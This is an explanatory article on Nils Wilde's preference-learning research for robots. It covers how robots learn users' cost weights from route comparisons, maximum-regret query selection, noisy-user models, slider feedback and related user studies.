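# Nils Wilde's preference-learning research as an approach to reward specification and alignment

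## Describing what a user wants as weights on features

Preference learning in robotics is a family of methods for finding out what a person wants from a robot by showing them possible behaviours and asking which is better. A robot that plans its own movements needs a rule that scores each behaviour, so that it can search for the best one. Roboticists call this rule a reward function if the robot looks for the highest score and a cost function if it looks for the lowest. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) observe in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* that writing a good one by hand can be extremely hard. A warehouse manager with no training in robotics probably cannot say how many seconds of delay it is worth to keep a robot out of a busy corridor, but can often pick the better of two routes on a map straight away.

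Nils Wilde is a roboticist who has worked on turning such choices into instructions a robot can use. Wilde completed a doctorate at the University of Waterloo in 2020 under Dana Kulić and Stephen Smith, was at TU Delft from 2021 to 2024, and is now an assistant professor in Halifax, according to Dalhousie University's profile *Dr. Nils Wilde*. Wilde's thesis, *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (2020), is about how non-experts can specify complex behaviour for autonomous robots.

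Most of the preference-learning papers date from 2018 to 2023. Since then the work has moved towards planning. TU Delft's publication list *N. Wilde* includes papers on assembling robot fleets, assigning deliveries to robots and computing good compromises between competing objectives. In *Cross-Entropy Optimization of Physically Grounded Task and Motion Plans* (2025), Matoses Gimenez, Wilde and colleagues used a physics simulator to plan how a robot can move objects with the help of its surroundings. Wilde connects the two lines of work in the abstract of an Oregon State University seminar talk, *Preference Learning and Multi-Objective Planning for Autonomous Systems*, noting that the right compromise between objectives often depends on the user, which leaves the problem of finding out what that user prefers.

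All of these papers are technical work on robots' routes and motions. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have similar difficulty stating goals, but connecting their problem to this work is an interpretation.

### Traffic rules with hidden weights

Wilde's preference-learning papers mostly model what a user wants as a set of weights on features. A feature is a measurable property of a behaviour, such as travel time or distance to another car. A weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts for a particular user. The cost of a behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The learner knows the features but not the weights. The model assumes only that people choose roughly as if they did this arithmetic, whether or not they do it in their heads.

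The robot finds the weights by asking the user questions, called queries. A query is usually a choice between two behaviours. In active preference learning, the robot selects the queries itself instead of working from a fixed list.

Wilde developed the method for industrial sites where robots share the floor with pedestrians and human drivers. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (2020), Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues let users draw traffic rules on a map: areas to avoid, zones with a speed limit, and one-way or two-way roads. The robot can already steer around obstacles without these rules, but it lacks context, such as which parts of the floor are for vehicles and which are full of people on foot.

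Users can easily draw rules for a robot, but it is hard to foresee how much those rules will slow it down. A single badly placed avoid zone can send the robot around half the building on every trip. Many users would let it cut through if they knew how much time that saved, at least where safety regulations don't require the rule. Wilde and colleagues therefore give each rule a hidden weight, which is the time saving at which the user would accept a violation. Users never have to state these weights, and most would struggle to. Because the weights are in seconds, they can be added directly to the travel time.

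The planner represents the map as a graph, a network of points joined by short stretches called edges, each with its own travel time. For a path P, the cost is

C(P) = t(P) + φ(P) · w

where t(P) is the travel time, w is the list of weights, and φ(P) counts, rule by rule, how many of the affected edges the path uses. Strictly, then, a weight is a price per edge, and a long drive through an avoid zone costs more than clipping its corner. For a speed limit, the graph has parallel edges between the same two points, a slow one that obeys the limit and a fast one that breaks it at a price.

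A one-way road carries a penalty for driving against the traffic and a reward, meaning a negative weight, for driving with it. A two-way road counts as two opposing one-way roads and so contributes four weights. If the reward for driving along a road exceeded the travel time, a robot could keep lowering its cost by going in circles, and the problem would have no sensible solution. Wilde and colleagues prevent this by keeping the reward for each edge slightly smaller than the travel time of the shortest edge on that road.

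### What two answers reveal

An invented example with a single avoid zone shows how the learning works. A robot has to carry parts from storage to an assembly line. The direct route crosses one edge of the zone and takes 60 seconds, and a detour around the zone takes 80. If the zone has weight w, the direct route totals 60 + w and the detour totals 80. The user picks the detour. For the detour's total to be no higher than the direct route's, w must be at least 20 seconds.

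On a second task, the direct route also crosses one edge of the zone and takes 60 seconds, but the detour now takes 95. This time the user lets the robot drive through the zone, so 60 + w is at most 95, and w is at most 35. After two clicks, the learner has narrowed the weight to between 20 and 35 seconds without the user having to name a number.

The general form is the same calculation with more rules in it. When a user prefers path i to path j, the weights must satisfy

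(φⁱ − φʲ) · w ≤ tʲ − tⁱ

which is a straight cut through the space of possible weights. With several rules in play, one answer seldom settles any single weight. If the user accepts a shortcut that crosses an avoid zone and also runs the wrong way down a one-way road, and the shortcut saves 30 seconds, the learner can conclude only that the two weights add up to 30 or less. It takes other queries to separate them.

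The feasible set consists of all weights that are consistent with the answers so far, assuming the answers contain no errors. It starts as a box in which each penalty's weight can lie anywhere from zero to the total travel time of every edge on the map, and each answer removes part of it. The robot begins at the strict end of the box, with a route that treats every rule as binding. Each query compares the best route so far with one alternative, and if the user prefers the alternative, it becomes the best route. The robot can drive the current best route between answers because the user has already approved it. Wilde and colleagues describe the user as "on-the-loop", meaning that the user can answer whenever they have time while the robot keeps working.

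### Different weights, same route

On the first task in the example, the robot goes around the zone if the user's true weight is anything above 20 seconds, whether 21 or 500. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, call two sets of weights equivalent if the same path is optimal for both. An equivalence region is the set of all weights equivalent to a given one. The first task has two regions, one on each side of 20 seconds, and the second task has its boundary at 35 seconds.

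The feasible weights range from 20 to 35 seconds, and all of them give the detour on the first task and the direct route on the second. Narrowing the range further would not change either route. The learner only needs weights that produce the same routes as the user's true weights.

This depends on the task, however. If a third job is added on which the detour takes 28 seconds longer, the remaining range splits in two again, because a user at 22 wants the direct route and a user at 33 wants the detour. An estimate that is as good as a perfect one for the existing jobs may be wrong for a new one, and no answer to the earlier queries would have shown this.

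Weights vary continuously, but a map has a finite number of paths and therefore a finite number of regions, so the learner can treat its task as picking one region from a list. The list may be enormous. Wilde, Kulić and Smith proved that counting the regions is #P-hard, which makes an exact count impractical on large maps, and their program works with a sample of regions instead. The regions also differ greatly in size, so a question can rule out a large volume of weights and leave the robot's choice of route almost as open as before. Wilde, Kulić and Smith later used this observation to choose queries in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020).

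### Users who make mistakes

A single wrong answer can permanently remove the user's true weights from the feasible set. Suppose the true weight for the zone is 25 seconds, but on the first task the user clicks the direct route by accident. The learner then limits the weight to at most 20, which rules out the true value. Later correct answers cannot restore it, and they may eventually contradict the mistaken one, leaving no weights that fit all the answers.

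The 2019 paper replaces the hard cut with probabilities. In its simplest version, the user has a constant probability p, which must be above one half, of giving the answer that fits the cost function. Instead of deleting regions, the learner multiplies each region's probability by a factor. The factor is p if the region lies wholly on the side of the cut that agrees with the answer, 1 − p if it lies wholly on the other side, and one half if it straddles the cut, since the answer fits only some of its weights. The learner then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

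If p is 0.9 and two regions start out equally likely, one answer raises the probability of the region it favours to 90 per cent. A second answer that agrees raises it to about 99 per cent, while one that disagrees returns both regions to 50 per cent. Setting p to 1 gives the original method, in which each answer completely rules out the region it counts against.

In another model, which Wilde, Kulić and Smith take from 2017 work by Sadigh and colleagues, the user is more likely to answer correctly when the two options differ more in cost. For the user with a true weight of 25, the options cost 85 and 80 in the first task, and 85 and 95 in the second. The constant model treats both answers as equally reliable, but the cost-difference model treats the second as more reliable because the costs differ by 10 rather than 5.

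That model seems closer to how people behave, and Wilde and colleagues grant that it is well motivated. But they object that the formula uses the absolute difference in cost, so changing the units changes its predictions about the user. If the same routes are measured in minutes instead of seconds, a gap of 5 becomes 0.083, and the formula predicts a nearly random choice. A scaling parameter can correct for this, but its value does not carry over from one map to the next. In their simulations, they had to tune it by hand for each scenario to get users who chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time.

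The constant model avoids this but wastes information, because it treats an easy choice as no more reliable than a hard one. The 2019 method could also use the cost-difference formula to set p, since it requires only that p exceed one half and allows it to vary from one pair of paths to another.

Wilde and colleagues also argue that assuming constant accuracy works better for people who have reasons the features do not capture, such as an operator whose preferences change with the day of the week. The evidence for this is weaker than for their other claims. They simulated users with accuracies of 0.7 and 0.85 and found that giving the learner an estimate 0.1 too high or too low made very little difference to the results. But those simulated users erred at random. An operator who always keeps robots away from one corridor, for a reason not shown on the map, errs in the same direction every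 time. When only one of two routes uses that corridor, the chance of a "correct" answer may drop below one half, and repeating the question would then only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong weights.

### Where the approach comes from

Rewards were described as weighted sums of features before this work, often in inverse reinforcement learning, which Wilde and colleagues call closely related to their own research. There, a person demonstrates a task and an algorithm looks for the reward function under which the demonstration would be the best thing to do. Demonstrations may require an expert or many repetitions, and some are nearly impossible because, for example, nobody can steer a swarm of robots by hand to show how it should move. Choosing between finished behaviours is much easier for a person.

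Sadigh and colleagues took that step for robots with continuous motions. As Wilde and colleagues recount it, the 2017 system showed people pairs of trajectories and learned weights for five features fixed beforehand. It converged over the course of 200 queries in simulation and ten queries were enough for the ten people in a user study to see improvement. Wilde's traffic rules differ mainly in where the features come from. Sadigh's features describe the robot and its motion and are the same for everyone, whereas Wilde's come from what each user has drawn, so two users of the same building may have entirely different features.

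Christiano and colleagues, also in 2017, brought pairwise choices into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. They trained a neural network to predict the reward from people's comparisons, an approach that later became familiar in language models as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style* (2018) compares a weighted sum of features with a neural network for making a robot move in, say, a sad way. People pick whichever of two motions looks sadder, and their choices train either function. With the network, engineers don't have to design features by hand, but its parameters have no meaning, such as 25 seconds for crossing a zone, that a user could check.

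## Choosing questions by their effect on behaviour

Once a robot has narrowed down a user's weights, it has to decide what to ask next. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) point out in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that finding the best series of questions is NP-hard. Researchers therefore usually pick one question at a time, choosing whichever should help most right away. Sadigh, Bıyık and their colleagues choose questions that reduce the robot's uncertainty about the weights, while Wilde's methods try to reduce its uncertainty about which behaviour the user wants.

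### Learning about the weights

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose the query that removes the most volume from the space of possible weights. If the user never makes mistakes, the best query is the one that comes closest to cutting the feasible set in half. For users who do make mistakes, volume removal maximises the average of

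1 − P(q | Q, w)

where P(q | Q, w) is the probability that a user with weights w gives answer q to query Q.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this formula. If both options are the same path, the user picks each with probability one half, whatever their weights. The query then scores one half, which they proved is the highest possible score, even though the answer teaches the robot nothing. They think volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best query tends to stop at a local optimum instead.

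They proposed information gain instead, which is the expected drop in entropy, a measure of how spread out the robot's beliefs about the weights are. An equivalent formula is

H(q | Q) − E[H(q | Q, w)]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty the user would have when answering, averaged over the possible weights. If the two paths are identical, the terms are equal and the score is zero, the lowest possible. Subtracting the user's uncertainty also favours questions the user can answer easily.

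Information gain still counts any reduction in uncertainty about the weights as progress, even if it could not change what the robot does.

### Counting routes

The 2019 method by Wilde and colleagues instead uses the probabilities of equivalence regions. It picks the question whose answer is expected to remove the most total probability before rescaling.

Suppose a robot can choose among five routes that take 60, 65, 75, 90 and 110 seconds and cross four, three, two, one and zero edges of an avoid zone, respectively. The best route depends on the weight, which is the penalty in seconds for each edge crossed, and changes when the weight passes 5, 10, 15 and 20. If the weight can be anything from 0 to 100, the 110-second detour is best for four fifths of the possible weights. The robot is currently using that detour and will compare it with one alternative.

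Volume removal picks the 90-second route because that question splits the weights at 20 seconds, the closest any available question comes to the middle. If the user prefers the 90-second route, four routes remain possible. Region removal picks the 60-second route, which splits the weights at 12.5 seconds. If all five routes start equally likely and the user makes no mistakes, either answer rules out two of them.

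If users' weights really are spread evenly up to 100, most users want the detour, and volume removal picks the better question. Region removal picks the better one if each route has about the same number of supporters. Neither assumption is based on data about people.

Wilde and colleagues later noted that counting regions makes learning slow on some tasks, because any one question affects only a few regions. The count also treats all wrong routes alike, even though a user who wants the 60-second route would hardly mind getting the 65-second one but might mind the detour a lot.

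### Maximum regret

The method that Wilde and colleagues introduced in 2020 takes the size of the mistake into account. Let P₁ be the best path for weights w₁. Its regret under some other weights w₂ is

r(w₁, w₂) = c(P₁, w₂) / c*(w₂)

where c(P₁, w₂) is the cost of P₁ judged by w₂, and c*(w₂) is the lowest cost that any path has under w₂. A regret of 1 means that planning with the wrong weights did no harm.

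In the earlier delivery task, the direct route takes 60 seconds and the detour takes 80. Before the user has answered any questions, the robot doesn't know how much weight they give to driving through the zone. A user with a weight of 10 seconds wants the direct route, which counts as 70 seconds for them. A user with a weight of 60 wants the detour, because the direct route would count as 120. If the robot plans with 60 and the true weight is 10, it takes the detour and the regret is 80/70, about 1.14. If it plans with 10 and the true weight is 60, it takes the direct route and the regret is 120/80, or 1.5. Either mistake would make the user worse off, so it is worth asking which route they prefer.

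Weights of 25 and 60 seconds are 35 seconds apart, but both lead to the detour, so the regret is 1 in both directions. A query built from them would show the user the same route twice.

The full procedure works as follows:

1. The program draws a random sample of weights and computes the best path for each.
2. For every pair of weights, it adds the regrets in both directions and multiplies the sum by the probability of each weight, given the answers so far.
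3. It shows the user the two paths that belong to the highest-scoring pair.
4. It updates the probabilities with the answer and returns to step 2.
5. After a set number of questions, it averages the weights according to their probabilities and returns the best path for that average.

Multiplying by the probabilities stops the robot from asking about extreme weights that earlier answers have made unlikely. It also means that two very likely weights with the same best path could outscore a useful pair, because their regrets add up to 2, not zero. A program that uses the ratio needs to skip such pairs, or it may show people identical options, just as volume removal can. The problem does not arise in the driving experiments, where the robot maximises a reward and Wilde and colleagues define regret as one minus the ratio of the rewards, which is zero for identical paths.

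The method also needs a planner that can find the best path for any weights. It searches a sample of weights because searching all of them would be a non-convex optimisation problem, which is hard to solve in general. If the sample is poor, the method can miss the most useful question.

### Results in simulation

To test region removal, Wilde and colleagues had people draw traffic rules on the layout of a real industrial facility, then simulated their answers. The three sets of rules had 26 to 52 weights each. Region removal converged within 30 questions in 70 per cent of 180 trials, and volume removal in 40 per cent. Whenever the probability of the region containing the true weights rose above one half, the trial went on to converge.

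The simulated users followed the cost-difference model that Sadigh's group assumes, so the choice of user did not favour region removal. In a second experiment, users answered wrongly 20 per cent of the time, regardless of how different the routes were. Convergence fell to 42 per cent for region removal and 20 per cent for volume removal. Sadigh and colleagues designed volume removal for continuous motions, but Wilde and colleagues adapted it to choose from a sampled list of routes and always include the current one. The comparison therefore tests two ways of scoring questions on a map and provides little evidence about the original system.

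The 2020 simulations compared maximum regret with information gain over ten questions. Wilde and colleagues reused a driving task from Bıyık's group, in which a car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle and four features describe the car's behaviour. They judged the results by path error, the extra cost of the learned path under the user's true weights. The two methods did about equally well. Maximum regret learned faster between the second and eighth questions, and information gain was slightly ahead at the end.

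An extended version of the task added features such as acceleration and minimum distance to the other car. Information gain improved little after the sixth question, while maximum regret brought three quarters of the trials very close to zero path error by the eighth. The two methods differed most in a navigation task with 19 weights, where maximum regret found the right path in nearly all trials after five questions. With information gain, the median path error reached zero at the eighth question, but the mean was still about 0.15 because some trials had large errors.

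These results suggest that maximum regret is most useful when there are many features. But Wilde's team ran all the comparisons itself, using only simulated users, and path error is close to what maximum regret is designed to reduce. On weight error, which is based on the angle between the learned and true weights, information gain did better in the four-feature task, and neither method did well in the other two.

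### What the proofs cover

An early version of Wilde's method is certain to find the best path if users never make mistakes. Wilde and colleagues argue that every answer removes at least one equivalence region, and since a map has finitely many routes, the robot eventually runs out of alternatives. This could take a very long time, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of rules.

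Counting the regions is #P-hard. Wilde and colleagues prove this using a worst case in which every edge of the map has its own rule. Any path can then be made the best one by setting the weights on its edges to zero and making all the others very large. Counting the regions therefore means counting every path from start to goal, a problem already known to be #P-complete.

For users who do make mistakes, they proved that the probability of the correct region converges to one almost surely, provided that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. This is because correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the long run. If a robot that assumes 90 per cent accuracy asks the same question ten times and gets seven correct answers, it assigns a probability of more than 99.9 per cent to the correct answer. The theorem puts no limit on how many questions convergence takes. It also assumes that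 the robot can consider every region, but the program uses a sample that may not include the correct one.

A result that sounds stronger applies to a variant in which both paths in a query can be new. At any point, the greedy choice of questions removes at least 63 per cent as much probability, measured before rescaling, as the best possible choice would. Volume removal has a similar guarantee, but Bıyık and colleagues write in their journal article that it "does not say much about the learning performance". They also acknowledge there that information gain has no such guarantee, correcting a claim in their 2019 paper.

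Maximum regret has no such guarantee either. Wilde and colleagues describe it as a heuristic that greedily reduces the largest likely error, and they do not prove a bound on how much regret remains after a given number of questions. The support for using it comes from the simulations.

### Regret as a measure of success

Weight error had been the usual way to score these methods. Wilde and colleagues argue that users care about what the robot does, not the weights in its planner. In the delivery example, if the user's weight is 60, a robot that plans with a weight of 25 has a path error of zero, and one that plans with a weight of 10 has a path error of 0.5.

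A good score on one task is useful mainly if it carries over to others. To test whether it does, the researchers drew 40 random users for the driving task and 200 random estimates of each user's weights. They scored every estimate with the other car in one starting position, then in five new ones. Path error in the new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the original scene, but only 0.28 with weight error. In the extended driving task, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

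In the navigation task, neither measure predicted anything about new trips, because the features are local. Learning how much a user dislikes traffic near the loading dock does not help with a trip through the storage area. The strongest result for maximum regret, finding the right path after five questions, is therefore weak evidence of how well the robot would do on its next trip on the same map.

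Two years later, Wilde was more sceptical. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) give an example in which a vehicle trades off path length against jerkiness, and the user weights the two equally. One estimate puts 40 per cent of the weight on length and another puts 60 per cent, so they have the same weight error, which therefore cannot be used to choose between them. On one trip, the 40 per cent estimate gives the better path. When the destination changes, the 60 per cent estimate gives a path as good as the user's favourite, and the 40 per cent estimate gives a worse one. Choosing the estimate with the higher reward on the first trip would therefore mean using the worse estimate on the second.

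They then prove that both kinds of measure can mislead, because the reward lost can be arbitrarily large unless the learned weights point in exactly the right direction. Suppose the true weight for an avoid zone is 25 seconds per edge, the robot has learned 24, and the direct route crosses ten of the zone's edges. If the detour takes 245 seconds longer, the robot drives straight through, because it counts the crossing as 240. The user counts it as 250 and so loses 5 seconds. With a hundred edges and ten times the extra detour time, the loss is 50 seconds, and it keeps growing with the size of the task. The loss stays at about 2 per cent of the detour's extra time, so it is less alarming if the ratio matters more than the total.

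The other theorem is more worrying for regret. However well an estimate does in training, it earns almost none of the possible reward on some test tasks. This could happen if the training trips never go near a zone that the user cares about a great deal. Fluri et al. (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove a related result for learned rewards in general.

These are worst cases, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also ran experiments with randomly generated users and tasks. For the driving task, the correlation between relative reward in training and testing averaged 0.48, far below the 0.92 reported in 2020. This time they calculated the correlation separately for each user and training scene, and it varied widely. The rank correlation averaged 0.76, so estimates that did better in training still tended to do better in testing. The average correlation was 0.80 for a drink-serving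 robot arm but only 0.44 for a simple vehicle.

The 2020 finding therefore looks too optimistic, at least as a general rule. Path error still better describes how a robot performs on the task at hand. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing on several tasks, perhaps chosen to be as hard as possible for the learned weights. They acknowledge that their planning problems were simple and that they did not examine how often the measures have misled published research.

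### Later work on learning only what matters

Maximum regret did not become the standard method. In 2024, Biyik and colleagues still used information gain to select batches of questions, because it had consistently done better than volume removal. One practical obstacle is having to compute good paths in advance. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) presents a way to sample these paths and uses relative regret to judge what the robot learns. Larger samples slowed learning slightly, apparently because the extra paths hindered the algorithm more than they helped.

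The idea behind maximum regret has spread further than the method. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues credit Wilde with showing that reducing uncertainty about weights can be the wrong goal. The group includes Bıyık and Anca Dragan, who had helped develop information gain and volume removal. But the group objects that maximum regret requires an efficient way to find the best behaviour for any reward function, which many robots lack.

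Their alternative lets the designer decide when two reward functions count as similar, for example when they rank the same behaviours in the same order. For each possible question, the program considers the answers a user might give and compares pairs of reward functions that fit each answer. It asks the question that should leave the paired functions most similar. The designer can measure similarity on behaviours from the setting where the robot will work, even if the questions come from a different setting. That could help with the navigation problem if someone knows in advance which trips will matter.

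Ellis and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In one experiment, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and they then tested the learned reward on a different make of arm. In another, the program learned standards of writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applied them to a philosophy forum. Their method beat information gain in both experiments and in a synthetic test with 15 features. They did not compare it with maximum regret, so it is unclear which works better when a good planner is available.

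## What the methods ask of users

Methods that have users choose between two behaviours can be demanding, though researchers often describe such choices as a light burden. Users may face only a few questions but find each one hard to answer, or they may get easy questions only after a lot of setup work. Maximum regret and information gain are mostly meant to reduce the number of questions. In the warehouse system, users must also draw the traffic rules before answering any questions.

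### Drawing the rules and relaxing them

In 2020, Wilde and colleagues tested the warehouse system on 31 people in sessions of about an hour. Participants practised on a small map, then drew rules for a simulated factory whose layout came from a real factory. They each drew between 10 and 38 rules, with an average of 21. They then answered up to 20 questions, each showing two routes for the same delivery, with their travel times and a list of the penalised rules each route broke.

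Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative to the robot's current route. On average, they chose the alternative in 44 per cent of questions.

The researchers measured the effect with the task time ratio, which is the average travel time of the robot's routes under a user's rules divided by the average with no rules. The ratio fell from 1.81 before the questions to 1.55 afterwards. The rules had therefore added 81% to the average travel time at first and 55% after the questions, which reduced the delay by about a third. Participants whose rules had slowed the robot most tended to see the largest improvements.

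However, faster routes don't prove that the robot learned people's preferences correctly. The learner starts with every rule binding, so its routes will usually get faster when a user accepts alternatives, and even someone who clicked at random would probably have ended up with a faster robot. The study had no comparison group, and nobody knew the participants' true weights. Participants rated how well they had specified the robot's behaviour, once after drawing the rules and again after the questions. The average stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10, so people do not seem to have felt that the questions improved their specifications much.

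The extra speed also made the robot slightly less predictable, because it had a wider choice of reasonable directions at each point on the map. The researchers' measure of this freedom, which equals 1 on a map with no rules, rose from 0.88 to 0.91.

Twenty-four of the 31 participants belonged to the University of Waterloo's engineering faculty, and ten had used the system before, so they were not typical warehouse staff. The repeat users gained less from the questions, apparently because they already knew how much their rules would slow the robot down.

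Four participants gave contradictory answers, which no single set of weights could fit. More participants may well have made mistakes, since a wrong answer can be consistent with the rest. This study used the early version of the system, which assumes error-free answers.

Almost half the participants wanted to change their rules while answering the questions. Seeing the routes had shown them what their rules did, but they could only choose between routes, not redraw a zone they had made too large. Some were frustrated at having to choose between two bad routes. Others rejected a route because it broke an important rule and a minor one, although they would have accepted breaking the minor rule alone, and the robot had no way to infer this.

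### How hard each question is

Wilde and colleagues argued that maximum regret would make individual questions easier as well. Two paths with high regret differ a lot in cost, so the better one should stand out. They tested this with the simulated users from the driving task, who prefer path P to path Q with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(P) − r(Q)))

where r is the user's reward for a path. A difference of 1.66 in reward gives a 0.84 chance of picking the better path, and a difference of 2.75 gives 0.94.

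In the four-feature driving task, the average chance of a correct answer was 0.94 with maximum regret and 0.84 with information gain. In the extended task, the figures were 0.96 and 0.92. Both methods scored 0.99 in the navigation task, so easier questions cannot explain why maximum regret had its largest advantage in learning speed there.

These figures come from a formula, so they do not measure anyone's effort. A person may struggle to compare two drives with very different rewards if one car brakes late and the other drifts out of its lane. A user may also easily see that one route enters a zone and the other does not, even if they like the two routes about equally. The figures also depend on the scale of the rewards, a problem Wilde and colleagues raised about this user model in 2019.

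Wilde and colleagues called for a user study of maximum regret, but later work with people has used regret differently or left the method out. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a study with 101 participants, used regret to measure what a robot had learned. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cited maximum regret but did not test it. The claim that maximum regret produces questions that are easier for people still seems to rest on simulation.

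CRED shares one part of Wilde's method, which is to show users pairs of behaviours that are each the best for some plausible set of weights. It uses information gain to choose which pairs to show. It can also change the setting to bring out differences between the options, for example by replacing grass with gravel on a street map. In the user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with CRED and with each of two other methods. They rated ease of choosing at a median of 6 out of 7 for CRED, compared with 4.5 for random motions in random settings and 5 for motions based on the robot's current best guess. They also reported less mental workload with CRED.

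Random motions were competitive in the simulated navigation task, but people found them harder to interpret, which suggests that a simulation can miss much of what makes a question difficult. CRED's results offer some indirect support for showing people only behaviours that a sensible user might want, but the study also changed the setting, and its results don't separate the two effects.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, separately tested which questions a robot asks and how it presents them. Twelve people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. In some conditions, the robot started with better beliefs, which directed its questions at a feature that earlier teaching had neglected. In some, it told the user which feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to a laptop.

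The better starting beliefs greatly improved what the robot learned but had no effect on workload. The explanations also improved learning, and they reduced workload and made the questions easier to answer. But some participants felt constrained by having to concentrate on one feature, and participants overall did not clearly prefer having explanations. The experimenters also told the robot which feature earlier teaching had neglected, which a robot would have to work out for itself in practice.

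Merker and colleagues then compared these answers with those of 12 other people who had taught a robot by moving its arm. Choosing between motions was much less physically demanding. But when physical demand was left out of the workload scores, they were 20.1 for choosing and 22.7 for demonstrating, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparisons may therefore save people less mental effort than researchers tend to assume.

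### Answering with a slider

A choice between two paths shows which one a user prefers, but not by how much. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets users indicate on a slider how strongly they prefer one path to the other.

The slider runs from −1, a strong preference for path Q, to 1, a strong preference for path P. A user who makes no errors sets it to

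ψ = (r(P) − r(Q)) / β

where β is the difference in reward at which this user pushes the slider all the way. Any larger difference also gets a 1 or a −1. Some people use the ends of a slider more readily than others, so the robot has to learn β along with the weights.

In the warehouse, suppose a user's weight for an avoid zone is 40 seconds and β is 50 seconds. The direct route takes 60 seconds and crosses one edge of the zone, so it costs this user 100. A detour of 80 seconds is better by 20, and the user moves the slider 0.4 of the way towards it. On another delivery the detour takes 95 seconds, which is better by only 5, and the user moves the slider 0.1 of the way. If w is the unknown weight, the robot now has two equations:

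w − 20 = 0.4β

w − 35 = 0.1β

Subtracting one from the other gives β = 50, and then w = 40. If the user had simply picked the detour both times, those choices would show only that w is at least 35.

The paper's proof uses the same idea. A slider answer shows which path is better and by how much, so if the user makes no errors, any weights that fit the answer also fit the corresponding choice. The feasible set after a series of slider answers therefore lies inside the feasible set after the corresponding choices. Since the worst-case error is the error of the worst estimate in the feasible set, it is never larger with a slider than with choices.

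The result is fairly weak. It does not show how much smaller the error is, and the robot's actual estimate could still happen to be better after choices than after slider answers. It also assumes that both users answer the same questions, but a robot that selects its own questions will usually ask different ones once the answers differ.

To model real users, the researchers add random noise to the slider position and round it to the nearest step. With a step of 1, users can only answer P, Q or "about equal". The researchers use this three-way choice as the baseline in their experiments.

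The main simulation used a driving task with ten features. The researchers combined 71 sets of true weights with four ways of using the slider, for 284 runs per method. The slider improved learning whether the robot selected questions by maximum regret, by information gain or at random. After 20 questions, the cosine between the learned and true weights was about 0.1 higher with the slider than with choices. With maximum regret and information gain, the behaviour learned from the slider earned nearly all of the possible reward, compared with about 97 per cent for choices.

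Maximum regret improved faster at first, reaching 96 per cent of the possible reward after five slider answers, compared with 92 per cent for information gain. But when the researchers tested how well each method predicted answers to random questions, maximum regret did worse than choosing questions at random. They suggest that it concentrates on behaviours close to the best and learns little about the others.

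The simulated users followed the slider model that the learner assumed, with a noise level of 0.1. For real people, a pilot with three participants gave an estimate of 0.35. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that such a high value may mean the model is inaccurate.

They then ran two studies in which people taught a robot how to serve a drink. Participants considered factors such as which drink it brought, how fast it moved and whether it passed over a pan. They answered ten questions with each method, rated the behaviour the robot had learned, and answered ten more slider questions so the researchers could check the robot's predictions. In the table, a prediction score closer to zero is better.

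| Study | Type of answer | How the robot chose questions | Prediction score | Rating of learned behaviour (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 people | Choice | Random | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 18 people | Slider | Random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 people | Slider | Information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| 14 people | Choice | Information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |
| 14 people | Slider | Information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |

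The slider clearly improved the predictions. Because the test questions also used sliders, the researchers repeated the analysis for the first study with a mixture of slider and choice questions, and the slider still did better. But people did not clearly prefer the behaviour learned from it. They rated the choice version slightly higher with random questions and the slider version slightly higher with information gain, but neither difference was statistically significant.

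Participants also rated choices as easier than the slider, at 4.5 and 4.6 out of 5 in the two studies, against 3.8 and 3.6. The researchers were surprised that participants did not find the slider more expressive.

Wilde and colleagues think the task may have been too simple. Ten questions of either kind were enough to find a behaviour that people liked, so the slider had little room to improve the ratings. If so, its better predictions were mostly about behaviours the robot would never choose. They conclude that the gain in learning outweighs the small loss of ease. That may be true if a robot needs to predict what someone will think of many different behaviours. But Wilde had argued a year earlier that users care about what a robot does, not the weights in its planner. By that standard, the studies do not show that the slider is worth the extra effort.

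Neither study used maximum regret to choose questions.

### Telling the robot what to change

Even with a slider, a user cannot explain what is wrong with a behaviour. With the method in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the user watches one motion instead of two and types a comment such as "move farther from the stove".

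The researchers train one neural network to turn motions into lists of numbers and another to do the same for sentences. If one motion stays farther from the stove than another, the difference between their lists should point in the same direction as the list for "move farther from the stove". When a user makes that comment, the program adds the sentence's numbers to those of the motion it just showed. The result represents an imaginary, improved motion, and the program learns that the user prefers it to the real one. It also infers that distance from the stove probably matters more to this user than the things they could have mentioned but didn't.

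Ten people taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan, using 20 rounds of comments and 20 of comparisons. Survey scores were 23.9 per cent higher on average for comments. Each round of comments also took 11.3 per cent less time, including typing, because people had only one motion to watch. Nine participants considered comments time-efficient, and only one said the same of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, while six said so of comments.

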